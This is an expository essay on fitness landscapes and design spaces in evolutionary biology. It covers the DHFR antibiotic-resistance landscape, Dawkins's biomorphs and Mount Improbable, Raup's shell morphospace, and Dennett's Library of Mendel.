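The largest test of peak-trapping in a living organism used DHFR, an enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli*. The antibiotic trimethoprim kills the bacterium by blocking this enzyme, and some mutations make the enzyme resistant. For *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues varied nine DNA letters that encode three of the enzyme's amino acids. They made nearly all of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants, grew them together in six cultures with the antibiotic, and used DNA sequencing to count each variant before and after. Variants that had become more common were fitter, and the counts gave a fitness value for 99.7 per cent of the possible variants.

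About 93 per cent of the variants did not work. Papkou and colleagues analysed 135,178 genotypes, made up of the 18,000 or so working variants and the non-working variants next to them. This landscape has 514 peaks, of which 74 are high and confer strong resistance. They simulated a million lineages that started from random genotypes and accepted mutations according to their chance of spreading through a large population. Although only 14 per cent of the peaks are high, 76.5 per cent of the lineages ended on one. A typical high peak could be reached by uphill steps alone from 69 per cent of all genotypes, and a typical low peak from just 28 genotypes.

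The DHFR data also show that working genotypes cluster, contrary to the random-scatter assumption. Each genotype has 27 neighbours, so if the 7 per cent that work were scattered at random, a working genotype would have about two working neighbours. The actual average is about 18, based on the number of connections that Papkou and colleagues report. Most of this clustering seems to come from the middle amino acid. Almost all working variants have aspartic or glutamic acid there, which four DNA triplets encode. If those four were required and the other two positions were free, there would be 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 working variants, close to the number observed. A smaller group of peaks has cysteine in the middle instead. On average, the set of genotypes that can reach one of these peaks overlaps by only 1.6 per cent with the set that can reach a high peak, a division that a random-scatter model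 would miss.

Papkou and colleagues' analysis gives little support to the explanation in Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023), which linked the result to high dimensionality. The shortest uphill path to a high peak was on average less than one mutation longer than the shortest path of any kind, and detours through extra dimensions played no major role. A more likely explanation is that aspartic and glutamic acid are chemically similar and have similar triplets, so the high peaks share one enormous region from which lineages can climb to many of them. Chance largely determined which peak a lineage reached. On average, a thousand lineages from the same starting genotype ended on about thirty different high peaks.

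Papkou and colleagues caution that they studied a tiny part of one gene. Li and Zhang therefore repeated the analysis on the full set of DHFR variants and on five other measured landscapes. In some of these, the measured quantity is a stand-in for fitness, such as how strongly a protein binds to its target. To gauge ruggedness, they compared the number of peaks before and after randomly shuffling the fitness values.

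| Landscape | Genotypes measured | Peaks | Peaks as a share of the number after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* DHFR, all variants | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| *E. coli* sequence that starts protein production | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
| Yeast transfer RNA | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
| Streptococcal binding protein | about 149,400 | 182 | 9% |

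All six landscapes have more than one peak, but fewer than a random landscape. The probability of ending among the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent, and was 69.1 per cent for the full DHFR set. On entirely random landscapes it was about 25 per cent. Li and Zhang conclude that DHFR's high figure is not a general property of landscapes. The probability was usually higher on smoother landscapes, with exceptions such as the fluorescent protein's, which had the lowest figure of the six despite being less rugged than DHFR's.

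Li and Zhang also correct a claim that made the DHFR result look more surprising. Papkou and colleagues had said that their landscape had about as many peaks as a maximally rugged one. They estimated the number of peaks in a maximally rugged landscape by multiplying the number of working variants by 1/28, the chance that a random genotype is fitter than all 27 of its neighbours. This estimate was too low, because a working variant with non-working neighbours is more likely to be a peak than a random genotype. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values of the working variants alone, they found an average of 1,487 peaks, nearly three times the real number. The DHFR landscape is therefore only moderately rugged, and a standard model with the same size and ruggedness predicts that lineages will do at least as well as they do on the DHFR landscape.

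A separate study of DHFR, by D'Costa and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. According to *How far can you go*, they found extensive epistasis in the enzyme, but also a highest peak that evolution could reach from most starting sequences. Such findings count against Wright's expectation that selection will usually leave a species on a poor peak, but only for short stretches of single genes. Real genomes have far more variable positions, and no experiment can measure every combination of them. Li and Zhang note that measurement errors tend to create false peaks, so the real landscapes may be somewhat easier to climb than their figures suggest.

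### Kaplan's proposal to drop the picture

Jonathan Kaplan argued in 2008 that biologists should abandon the picture of the landscape and rely on formal models, even when the results are hard to grasp intuitively. He objected that the picture had confused biologists about what its features represent and what real landscapes look like, not merely that it leaves things out, as any useful image does.

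The holey landscape supports him more than its name suggests. When only one genotype in 4,500 is viable, the landscape is almost all hole, rather than a sheet with some holes in it. On a flat sheet, the viable genotypes would be scattered specks. They are connected only because each genotype has thousands of neighbours, which no drawing on paper can show. A reader who relied on either picture, the hills or the sheet, would get the wrong answer about whether a lineage can get from one place to another, which is the question the picture was supposed to help with.

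Formal models can mislead too. The expectation that lineages on a rugged landscape would mostly end on low peaks came partly from random models such as NK, and the mistake about DHFR's ruggedness came from a calculation error. Biologists needed measurements to learn which models were close to the truth. Plutynski tries to reconcile the charge that the landscape is incoherent with the view that it is a useful heuristic, and the later research suggests how both could be right. "Peak", "path" and "basin" have exact definitions on a network of genotypes, so biologists can count all three without drawing hills. Papkou and colleagues did this, and their work fits Kaplan's proposal in substance but keeps the picture's vocabulary.

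Biologists do not fully agree on what navigability means. In 2017 one group defined it as the ability to reach the highest peak by mutation and selection, and another defined it as the ease of reaching alternative phenotypes. Srivastava and colleagues find that there is still no agreed measure. Biologists usually count peaks instead, or count cases of reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two mutations is harmful alone but beneficial when the other is present, as in the two jaw genes. A landscape cannot have several peaks without some form of this interaction. But a landscape with many genes can have a single peak even if almost every pair of them interacts this way, so a drawing of almost any two genes would show a valley that does not trap anything. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to measure navigability by where evolving populations end up.

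## Dawkins's biomorphs, shells and Mount Improbable

In 1986 the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins wrote a computer program that draws a body for every genotype in a small space, whereas a measured landscape such as DHFR's gives each genotype only a fitness. The drawings are branching stick figures called biomorphs. Dawkins used them in his book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how much selection can build from small random changes.

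### How biomorphs grow and breed

A biomorph has nine genes, each of which is a whole number. The first eight genes, g₁ to g₈, fix the direction and length of eight arrows. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, number them like this:

| Arrow | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | −g₃ | −g₂ | −g₁ | 0 | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | 0 |
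| Upwards | g₇ | g₆ | g₅ | g₄ | g₅ | g₆ | g₇ | g₈ |

The ninth gene, g₉, controls growth. The program draws arrow 4 as a trunk, at g₉ times its length. From the tip it draws arrows 3 and 5, at g₉ − 1 times their length. From each new tip it draws the arrows numbered one below and one above the arrow that ends there, again reducing the multiple by one. It stops after drawing at a multiple of 1. The numbers run in a ring, so arrows 8 and 1 are adjacent.

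Suppose that g₁, g₂, g₄ and g₅ are 1, g₆ is 0 and g₉ is 3. The trunk is three units tall. Two branches leave its tip diagonally, and each ends in two short twigs, one pointing up and one outwards, so the tree has seven lines. Genes 3, 7 and 8 have no effect on it, because growth stops before the program reaches the arrows they control. If a mutation raises g₉ to 4, the seven lines grow longer, eight new ones appear, and genes 3 and 7 begin to affect the tree.

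A mutation raises or lowers one gene by one. Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that the screen showed a parent in the middle with its mutant offspring around it (he remembered eight, which an editor's note corrects to fourteen). The user clicked on one offspring, which moved to the centre and produced its own litter. The program has no formula for fitness, so a biomorph succeeds only if the user picks it. Dawkins bred figures that he named after a scorpion, a tree frog and a fox, among other things.

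The size of the space depends on how far the genes can vary. Martin and colleagues let the first eight run from −3 to 3 and the ninth from 1 to 8, which gives 7⁸ × 8 = 46,118,408 genotypes. Dawkins's ranges were somewhat wider. If the first eight genes ran from −9 to 9, there would be about 136 billion genotypes. In the smaller space, each genotype has at most 18 neighbours, and no two genotypes are more than 55 mutations apart.

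Dawkins claimed that breeding a new biomorph is really finding it, even though it feels like creating it, because the creature already had its place in the space. In one sense this is plainly true, since the drawing rule determines what the biomorph for every set of nine numbers looks like before anyone runs the program. The Library of Mendel extends the idea to DNA, where it is less secure because no fixed rule turns a sequence into an animal. *The Blind Watchmaker*, a review of Dawkins's book in the London Review of Books, asks what hardware the genes are supposed to run on. An egg seems the obvious candidate, but eggs are themselves products of development.

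A creature can also have a definite place and still be very hard to find. Dawkins once bred an insect shape without recording its genes, and it took him a long time to breed it again, even though he remembered the forms along the way. Martin and colleagues studied a similar case, a beetle shape 13 mutations away from a dot. With 18 possible mutations at each step, the chance of following one particular 13-step route at random is 1/18¹³, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Other routes lead to the same beetle, so the true chance of reaching it is closer to the beetle's share of the whole space, four genotypes in 46 million.

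### The weasel program

Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, to explain how selection makes such searches feasible. The line has 28 characters, and each could be any of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space), so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings. In single-step selection, every attempt starts afresh and must match the whole line. A computer making a billion attempts a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years on average to find it.

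Cumulative selection keeps partial successes. In Martin and colleagues' simplified version, a monkey types at random and each letter stays fixed once it is right. Each letter takes 27 keystrokes on average, so the 28-character line takes about 28 × 27 = 756. Dawkins's program instead made copies of a random string with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and bred from that.

The program is fast because every correct letter counts, whatever the other letters are. Its landscape has no epistasis, like Kauffman's single-peaked landscape with K = 0. If only complete words counted, the program would have to find METHINKS in a single step, among 27⁸ or about 280 billion eight-character strings. The example shows what selection can do if useful intermediates exist, but it doesn't show whether they do.

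The biomorph program has no prearranged target, so it escapes the more familiar objection that the answer is supplied in advance. Nobody stored an insect in it for comparison, and a user can change direction with every litter. But the user selects on aesthetic grounds and with foresight, whereas Bullock writes in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that natural selection pressures are "neither aesthetic nor aiming at a prearranged target". A user can put up with a dull figure for ten generations because it might lead somewhere interesting, but natural selection cannot favour a variant for what its descendants might become. Martin and colleagues point out that the two programs share another weakness, because both need fitness to rise through a long series of intermediates.

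### Mount Improbable and the eye

*Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996) is Dawkins's main attempt to show that such series exist in nature. He pictures a complex organ at the summit of a mountain with a sheer cliff on one side and a long, gentle slope on the other. Producing the organ in one lucky mutation would be like leaping up the cliff. Cumulative selection is like climbing the slope, and every step must improve on the one before.

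The eye is the standard test, because people have often doubted that part of an eye would be any use. Dawkins (1986), in *The Blind Watchmaker*, replied that even a crude eye may let an animal detect the direction of a predator, which can decide whether it lives. In 1994 the Swedish biologists Dan-Erik Nilsson and Susanne Pelger built a model of this kind of argument. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, backed by dark pigment and covered by a transparent layer, which detects light but forms no image. They then changed its shape gradually and used optics to calculate how much detail each version could resolve.

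First the patch sinks into a cup. The rim shades some of the cells from each direction, and as the cup deepens, each cell receives light from a narrower range of directions. Next the opening shrinks, which sharpens the image as in a pinhole camera but lets in less light, so at some point a smaller hole stops helping. A lens can then improve the image further. Part of the transparent material becomes slightly denser and bends the light a little, and further increases in density bring it to a focus. Resolution improves throughout, from the patch to the camera eye. Small changes also add up quickly, since a part that grew 1 per cent longer at each step would double in length in 70 steps and be a thousand times as long in about 700.

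Nilsson and Pelger's model is a calculation about shapes, not a simulation of a mutating population. It makes a strong case that the slope has no gaps, at least for the optics. Living animals also occupy parts of the slope. *Nautilus*, a swimming relative of squids, has a pinhole eye, for example. But the model starts with light-sensitive cells already in place, leaves out the nerves an animal needs to use a sharper image, and assumes that mutations will supply each small change when it is needed.

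In *The Museum Of All Shells*, Dawkins acknowledges that this last assumption can fail. Predation may favour faster antelopes, but if antelopes don't differ genetically in speed, selection can't make them faster, and the mountain has no slope in that direction. Some biologists think pigs lack wings because wings would not help them, while others think it is because no pig was ever born with the stubs of wings. Dawkins found Mount Improbable too simple to illustrate this dispute, so he used a museum instead.

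### Raup's shells and the museum of all animals

The museum holds every animal form that has existed or could be imagined, and each stands next to those it most resembles. Along one gallery the horns get longer, and along another the teeth get sharper. Animals vary in thousands of ways, so the building needs thousands of dimensions. Coiled shells are a rare exception. They need only three, because a shell grows by adding material at its open edge and usually keeps the same proportions as it does so. Dawkins gave Raup's three numbers names that are easier to remember:

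- Flare, Raup's W, is the factor by which the spiral widens in one full turn. With a flare of 2, it doubles. A cockle opens so fast that its flare is in the thousands.
- Verm, Raup's D, is the distance from the centre of the spiral to the inner edge of the tube, divided by the distance to the outer edge. A high value means a thin, worm-like tube.
- Spire, Raup's T, measures how fast the coil moves along its axis. *Nautilus* coils in one plane and scores 0, while a snail with a pointed shell scores higher.

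Flare (W) and verm (D) together determine whether neighbouring turns touch. Suppose the outer edge of the tube is one centimetre from the centre. After one more turn, the outer edge is W centimetres away and the inner edge D × W. If D × W = 1, the new turn just touches the old one. If the product is larger, there is a gap between them. If it is smaller, the tube must either wrap around its earlier turns, as in *Nautilus*, or shift sideways into a cone.

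Raup drew his theoretical shells with an analog computer and an oscilloscope, as *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* recounts. He counted the shape of the tube's opening as a fourth parameter, and assumed that the four were independent and could be combined in any way. Dawkins later put a shell-drawing rule into his breeding program and called the result Blind Snailmaker. Its users could breed familiar shells, then go on to breed shells that no known animal has.

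Real shells occupy much less than half of Raup's cube. Ammonites, extinct relatives of *Nautilus*, are mostly found along the wall where spire is zero. Snails spread out from there towards higher spires, while clams and other two-part shells fill the region of high flare. But the fraction occupied depends on how the axes are scaled. Dawkins made each equal step on his flare axis a tenfold increase, so that snails and cockles would fit on one page. On an ordinary scale running into the thousands, all the snails and ammonites would fit in a thin slice. Some shells also have no single place in the cube, because their proportions change as they grow. The shell specialist Geerat Vermeij suspects that most molluscs change in this way to some extent.

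Palaeontologists have mapped in detail the region occupied by ammonoids, the larger group that includes the ammonites. Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, combined a survey of 598 genera from before the great extinction 252 million years ago with one of 392 genera from after it. Plotted by flare and verm, nearly all the genera fall within a rough triangle, and most of the surrounding space is empty. Mass extinctions 372, 359 and 252 million years ago each left few survivors, whose descendants each time spread out to fill almost the same triangle. Between any two of the three periods that followed these extinctions, the triangles shared 71 to 84 per cent of their combined area.

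### Why a region is empty

Biologists explain such gaps in three ways:

- The missing forms would be unfit. Raup favoured this explanation for shells, which might be too weak, too easy to attack or too wasteful of material.
- The missing forms are impossible to grow, because no mutation can make development produce them.
- The missing forms could grow and survive, but no lineage has tried them yet.

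The ammonoids are evidence against the last explanation, at least for the regions they left empty. If lineages had not yet reached those regions, the ones that restarted from a few survivors should have stopped in different places each time. Instead, they refilled the same triangle. This is weaker evidence against the idea that the missing shapes were impossible to grow, because the survivors passed on their way of growing along with their shapes.

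Along one border of the occupied region, though, there is evidence that shells are missing because they would be unfit. This border lies near the curve D × W = 1, beyond which the turns no longer touch. Open coils are weaker and meet more resistance in water. Animals can clearly grow them, since the probable ancestors of the ammonoids and some later ammonoids did. *Spirula*, another relative of the squids, also has an open coil, but it carries the shell inside its body as a float. Dawkins suggests that *Spirula* could evolve this form because the shell no longer has to protect the animal.

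Tendler and colleagues explain the whole triangle by trade-offs. If a shell has several jobs and no shape is best at all of them, selection should favour the best compromises. Under fairly general assumptions, the best compromises among three jobs fill a triangle, and each corner is the best shape for one of the jobs. One corner of the ammonoid triangle is close to the shape that encloses the most space for a given amount of shell. Another is close to the shape with the least drag, according to an earlier researcher's measurements on plexiglass models. Tendler and colleagues propose that the third corner is the best shape for rapid growth. This match is the weakest of the three, because the fossil data contain no growth rates and Tendler and colleagues chose the job after seeing where the corner was.

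The Spanish biologist Pere Alberch argued that development alone can leave gaps. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch’s ideas* describes his thought experiment, in which a population breeds at random for many generations with selection reduced to a minimum. If its members still occupied only some of the conceivable forms, selection could not be the reason. Dawkins leans towards selection as the explanation but says he has an open mind. He also concedes that two animals may be less close than they look, because neighbours in the museum are forms that a single mutation can connect, and these need not resemble each other. But he insists that only selection can explain why an organ is well designed for its task, whatever limits development imposes.

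### The evolution of evolvability

Development can also open up new regions. Dawkins later enlarged the biomorph program from nine genes to sixteen. Some of the new genes repeated a body unit along an axis, like the segments of a centipede, and others added new kinds of mirror symmetry. He could then breed a much wider, though still limited, range of figures.

Dawkins saw a parallel with the first segmented animals. He reasoned that an animal cannot have one and a half segments, so the first must have differed sharply from its parents. Such a jump is far more plausible than the sudden appearance of an eye, because the embryo already has what it needs to make one segment and only has to do so twice. The segments can then evolve differences from one another. Dawkins guessed that changes this important might happen once in a hundred million years.

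Dawkins presented the idea as "The Evolution of Evolvability" at a 1987 workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos. The word "evolvability" goes back at least to 1931, but Martin and colleagues credit Dawkins's paper with starting its modern use. Dawkins compared whole systems of development by the range of bodies each can produce, while Wagner's later measure compares genotypes or phenotypes within one system.

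His example also limits the claim that breeding a biomorph amounts to finding it. A segmented biomorph has no place in the nine-gene space, so no amount of breeding there could produce one. The old space can be seen as a slice of the sixteen-gene space with the new genes switched off, but a lineage confined to that slice could not leave it until Dawkins rewrote the program. In the later arthromorph program, which he made with the Apple programmer Ted Kaehler, mutation could produce comparable jumps without any reprogramming.

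### Common forms and fit forms

Adding genes changes which biomorphs are possible. Martin and colleagues asked how often the possible ones appear. They could draw all 46 million genotypes in their version of the space, so they did not need a random sample. They scaled each drawing to fit a grid of 30 by 30 squares, marked every square that contained enough line, and counted drawings with the same marked squares as the same.

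The genotypes produced about 9.8 million distinct figures, some from far more genotypes than others. About nine million of the figures come from only two genotypes each. At the other extreme, an eighth of all genotypes have a ninth gene equal to 1, and these produce only a vertical line or a dot. Estimates of each figure's complexity showed that, across the space, some simple figures are common and others are rare, but no complex figure is common, which is an example of simplicity bias.

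Much of the bias comes from genes that have no effect. The seven-line tree described earlier does not use genes 3, 7 and 8, so those genes can take any of 7³ = 343 combinations of values without changing it. Reversing the signs of g₁, g₂ and g₃ together only swaps the two sides of a symmetrical figure, which doubles the total to 686. A figure that uses all nine genes usually has only the two genotypes related by this reversal. Unused genes don't explain all of the bias, because simple figures were still the most common when Martin and colleagues fixed the ninth gene at 8, so that every drawing went through all eight rounds of growth. Most of the biomorphs Dawkins illustrated in his book are complex and probably come from very few genotypes, so a user who breeds for interesting figures is working against the bias.

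Martin and colleagues then simulated populations of 500 biomorphs in which only three figures could survive. Every population began with the least fit of the three, and a single mutation could turn it into either of the others. One of these was the fittest, but the other was about fifty times more likely to appear. At the mutation rate they used, the frequent figure would appear about once in 230 generations and the fittest about once in 12,000. At every fitness advantage they tested, the frequent figure usually took over first, often before the fittest had appeared. No single mutation connected the two, so a population that had settled on the frequent figure would have had to go back through the original, less fit one to reach the fittest.

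The rarer figure's fitness could not affect when it first appeared. Its chances improved slightly when the frequent figure had only a small advantage and so took longer to spread. The outcome also depends on mutations being scarce. In a population large enough to produce both figures every few generations, they would compete directly, and the fitter one should usually win.

These simulations suggest that a missing form need not be impossible to grow. Development may be able to produce it and selection may favour it, but the mutations that lead to it may be so rare that another form takes over first. It is harder to establish how often this happens in real bodies, since nobody can list all the genotypes of a mouse. Martin and colleagues cite supporting evidence from experiments on mouse teeth, where mutations that simplify a tooth seem to be more common than those that make it more complex,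 which require coordinated changes in several developmental pathways. Mouse teeth are complex despite this bias, perhaps because selection favours complex shapes. There are also many more complex forms than simple ones, so a mutation can often produce some complex form even if each particular one is rare.

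## From the Library of Babel to the Library of Mendel

Nobody can list all the genotypes of a mouse, but we can imagine the list. Dennett did so in 1995 with his Library of Mendel, adapted from an older fantasy about a library of all possible books.

The German schoolteacher Kurd Lasswitz calculated the size of such a library in his short story *Die Universalbibliothek* (Lasswitz, 1904). A Breslau newspaper first printed the story in December 1904, though some accounts date it to 1901. In it, a professor tells a magazine editor that a hundred characters, including the blank space, are enough to write anything. A volume of 500 pages, with 40 lines of 50 characters on each page, holds a million characters. There are therefore 100^1,000,000, or 10^2,000,000, possible volumes, and the library has one copy of each. The professor estimates that this number, printed in full, would be about four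 kilometres long.

The lost works of Plato are in the library, and so is every false version of them. The library also has a correct catalogue, but it is shelved among all the possible wrong ones. Shelf marks would not help either, because each would need two million digits to distinguish 10^2,000,000 volumes. That is two digits for every character in a book, so copying out a shelf mark is as much work as writing the book. Lasswitz's professor concludes that people should write the books they need instead of searching for them.

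In *La Biblioteca Total* (1939), the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges credits the psychologist Gustav Theodor Fechner with inventing the library and Lasswitz with first describing it. Borges cites no text by Fechner, but Lasswitz had written Fechner's biography and may have taken the idea from him. Borges also recalls Lewis Carroll's 1893 remark that, because a language has a limited number of words, authors would soon ask themselves "which book?" instead of "what book shall I write?" Dawkins made much the same point when he said that breeding a biomorph is really finding it.

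In his essay, Borges wrongly gave the alphabet in Lasswitz's story 25 symbols instead of a hundred, and wrongly claimed that Lasswitz wanted people to build the library. A couple of years later, as The New York Sun's *A Universe of Books* recounts, he developed the essay into his own story, "The Library of Babel". Its characters live in a seemingly endless honeycomb of bookshelves. Each book has 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line. With 25 symbols to choose from, that gives about 10^1,834,000 books, which are shelved in no order.

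The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1987), in *Quiddities*, reduced the library to two volumes. He first replaced the alphabet with a version of Morse code with only two signs, a dot and a dash. Texts become longer, but a text that does not fit in one volume can continue in another. The volumes can therefore be shorter, as long as readers can reuse them. If each holds 17 signs, 2¹⁷ = 131,072 volumes are enough to spell out everything. If each holds a single sign, two volumes are enough, one with a dot and one with a dash (or a 0 and a 1, in Dennett's retelling). But they are useful only to a reader who already knows what order to read them in. In the same sense, four bottles containing the four chemical letters of DNA are a complete library of genomes.

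Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, connected Borges's library with Dawkins's biomorphs in *Out of Control* (1994), a year before Dennett's book appeared. Kelly calls Dawkins the first librarian of an artificial world of this kind. He noted that Borges's books are mostly gibberish, whereas almost any set of biomorph genes produces a coherent figure, because the genes control rules of growth and not individual dots on the screen. Kelly suggested improving Borges's library in the same way, by filling the books with whole words instead of letters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and an average of six characters per word, including the space, Lasswitz's library would shrink to about 10^833,000 volumes. Most would still make no sense, but a visitor would be more likely to find something comprehensible.

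### Vast and Vanishing

In Dennett's version of Borges's library, each book has a million spaces, each filled with one of a hundred characters, the same figures as Lasswitz's. The number of books is finite, but it is so much larger than the number of particles in the observable universe that "astronomical" is far too weak a word for it. Dennett calls such numbers Vast, short for "Very-much-more-than-astronomically", and the correspondingly small fractions Vanishing.

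A Vanishing fraction of the library can still contain a Vast number of books. Dennett's example is *Moby Dick* and its misprinted copies. The book has a million characters, each with 99 alternatives, so 99 million copies differ from the original by one character. About 5 × 10¹⁵ differ by two. Copies with eleven misprints outnumber the particles in the observable universe, and about 10^5,428 copies have a thousand misprints. A thousand misprints is only two per page, so nearly all of these copies would still be readable, yet they make up one in 10^1,994,572 of the library's volumes.

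Dennett pictures a spaceship that travels through this "Moby Dick galaxy" at the speed of light for centuries, passing only versions of *Moby Dick*. That would be true if the books stood side by side in ordinary space. But it is false in the arrangement that matters for evolution, where neighbouring books differ by one character and no two books are more than a million steps apart. A traveller who changed one random character per second would have altered about 70 per cent of *Moby Dick* within two weeks. This makes the galaxy easy to leave, though nearly every route out leads to gibberish.

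Dennett adds that a traveller looking for *David Copperfield* could hardly tell which direction to take, even with the text of both books in hand. But the text of *David Copperfield* would be enough, because the traveller could compare it with the current volume and correct one character at a time. Dawkins's weasel program also uses a target text in this way, which natural selection cannot do.

### The Library of Mendel

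The three billion letters of the human genome would fill 3,000 of Dennett's volumes. His Library of Mendel consists of all the 3,000-volume sets that contain only the letters A, C, G and T. The number of sequences of the full length is

4^(3 × 10⁹) ≈ 10^(1.8 × 10⁹),

a one followed by 1.8 billion zeros. In the type that Lasswitz's professor had in mind, it would be about 3,600 kilometres long. Adding every shorter sequence increases the total by only a third.

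Dennett set the length limit arbitrarily, and it is too low for some real animals, such as certain lungfish, whose genomes are more than ten times as long as the human one. A higher limit would include them, but the library would still leave out any life based on different chemical letters. Dennett acknowledges this and says conclusions drawn from the library may need revision for any broader notion of possibility.

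He assumes that most of the sequences would not produce a living organism. As with *Moby Dick*, the viable ones could be a Vanishing fraction and still be Vast in number. Nobody knows the true fraction, but if only one in 10^1,000,000,000 were viable, there would still be about 10^800,000,000 viable sequences.

A Vast number of viable genomes would not show that there are many unfamiliar kinds of organism. Suppose that people differ at just a thousand places in the genome, with two variants at each. These variants can combine in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways. Ordinary reproduction shuffles them all the time, so most of the combinations should be viable. This gives a Vast number of viable genomes, all of them human. Anyone who claims that workable designs greatly outnumber those that have existed therefore has to count kinds of organism, not sequences.

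### Possibility as accessibility

Dennett uses the library to define something as biologically possible if and only if it is an instance of an accessible genome or a feature of what such a genome produces. Accessibility again depends on the starting point and the available ways of changing a genome. Plants that glow in the dark are accessible from today's species if genetic engineering is allowed, since engineers have already made them with firefly genes. Tigers were an extremely remote possibility on the early Earth because complex cells and oxygen-producing plants had to come first.

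This makes possibility a matter of degree. Dennett would like to rank ten-pound tomatoes, aquatic dogs, flying horses and flying trees by how accessible they are. He concedes that some philosophers will not accept this as a definition of possibility, and offers it to them as a replacement for one.

A contest that Kelly describes shows why the method of searching a design space matters. Dawkins had bred a biomorph shaped like a chalice, and he offered $1,000 to the first person who could find it again. He did not expect to pay, but Thomas Reed, a software engineer in California, succeeded within a year. Reed searched for about 40 hours, 38 of which he spent altering individual genes and watching what changed. He said he could never have found the chalice by breeding. Dennett tends to treat "nearer" and "easier to get to" as the same thing, but an engineer can get from one biomorph to another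 far more easily than a breeder can, even though the number of mutations between them is the same.

One objection to the definition is that it is circular, since "accessible" seems to mean "possible to reach". Dennett answers that he is defining biological possibility in terms of physical possibility, which he takes as given. Every genome in the library is physically possible, since all DNA sequences are stable, and a path is open if no law of physics blocks it. This removes the circularity, but Dennett admits that physical possibility still needs explaining. He also has to assume that physics leaves more than one path open. If only what actually happens were possible, every genome that never forms would be inaccessible.

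The definition also gives Dennett a partial answer to a puzzle Quine posed in 1953. Quine asked how many possible men are in a certain doorway, and whether the possible fat man and the possible bald man are the same man. Possible genomes are easy to count, because a difference of even one letter makes two genomes distinct. But a count of genomes does not give the number of different men they would produce, so Quine's question about the men remains unanswered.

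Some biologists would prefer to define biological possibility by laws of biology, as physical possibility is defined by laws of physics. Dennett does not rule such laws out, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes one. According to Dollo's law, for example, evolution is irreversible. Dawkins regards this as a consequence of probability, because a lineage is very unlikely to retrace a long series of steps in so large a space. Other apparent laws may be accidents of history, like the QWERTY keyboard layout, which kept early typewriters from jamming and survived because so many people had learned it.

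Dennett also expects the complaint that his definition is too gene-centred, because it excludes any creature that no accessible genome could produce. He replies that this follows from Darwin's discovery that all living things are related by descent. He counts the products of future technology as possible, since engineers and their tools belong to the tree of life, and he also counts life from other planets if it has its own tree. But common descent doesn't establish a special role for genes, because parents pass on more than DNA.

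### A genome needs a cell to read it

In *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell names the Library of Mendel as her favourite thought experiment in the book, but observes that the book contains very little biology. Much of the biology that the library leaves out concerns how a sequence becomes an animal. A cell has to read the DNA, make proteins from it and divide many times, and its descendants have to reach the right places in the embryo. Dennett compares a genome to the score of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which would be little use on Mars without violins and people to play them. He writes that the dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* are a fantasy for the same reason. Even complete dinosaur DNA could not produce a dinosaur without a dinosaur's ovary, which no longer exists.

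Dennett sets the problem aside by giving the library a single standard reader, which can build a turnip or a tiger depending on the text. He argues that even with millions of different readers, most texts would be gibberish to all of them, because practical languages are Vanishingly few compared with texts. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that most of the library is gibberish, but it does not show that the library holds all possible organisms. If one kind of egg can turn a sequence into an animal and another kind cannot, then specifying an organism takes both a sequence and a reader, and the library holds only the sequences. Biomorphs show how much depends on the reader, since their coherence comes from Dawkins's drawing rule and not from anything special about their numbers.

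In ordinary evolution, a mutant's DNA is almost the same as its mother's, so her egg can usually read it. An engineer who wants to jump to a distant part of the library must assemble the DNA and also have a cell that can use it. Engineers therefore have less freedom to choose among organisms than among sequences, unless they can also build the cell.

### Viability depends on the environment

A tiger needs oxygen and prey, and for most of the Earth's history it would have died for lack of one or the other. Much of any organism's environment consists of other organisms, so what counts as viable changes as they evolve. The effect of a single gene can also depend on the environment. Dawkins imagines a gene that causes a brain lesion that prevents a person from learning to read. Where children go to school, it is a gene for dyslexia, but in a prehistoric population it might have had no noticeable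 effect.

Dennett's solution is to start with present environments and extrapolate cautiously to others. That is sensible, but it means that nobody could permanently sort the library into viable and inviable genomes. The tiger's genome is viable today but would not have been three billion years ago. If we counted an organism as possible when it would survive in at least one environment, we would have to decide which environments are possible, and most of those contain other organisms. The library could still hold the genome of every possible organism, but nobody could identify those genomes from its contents alone.

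### The green-striped giraffe

Dennett points out that there may be no DNA sequence that would develop into a giraffe with green stripes, even though zebras have stripes and drakes have green feathers. A genome works more like a recipe than a list of traits such as "green" or "stripe", and the process of growth may never produce that combination. Dennett cites James Murray's mathematical models of how animals develop their markings, which readily produce a spotted animal with a striped tail but not a striped animal with a spotted tail. Development may also rule out some intermediate forms, so a species might be able to grow tusks of 20 or 40 centimetres but not 30.

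It is hard to prove that such an animal is impossible. Dennett notes that growers can get a whole fresh pear into a narrow-necked bottle, which also looks impossible, by hanging the bottle on the tree and letting the pear grow inside. Kelly reports that Dawkins searched his biomorphs for the letters of his own name and never found a passable D or K. A computer could check whether those letters exist by drawing every biomorph, but no computer could search the whole Library of Mendel for a giraffe.

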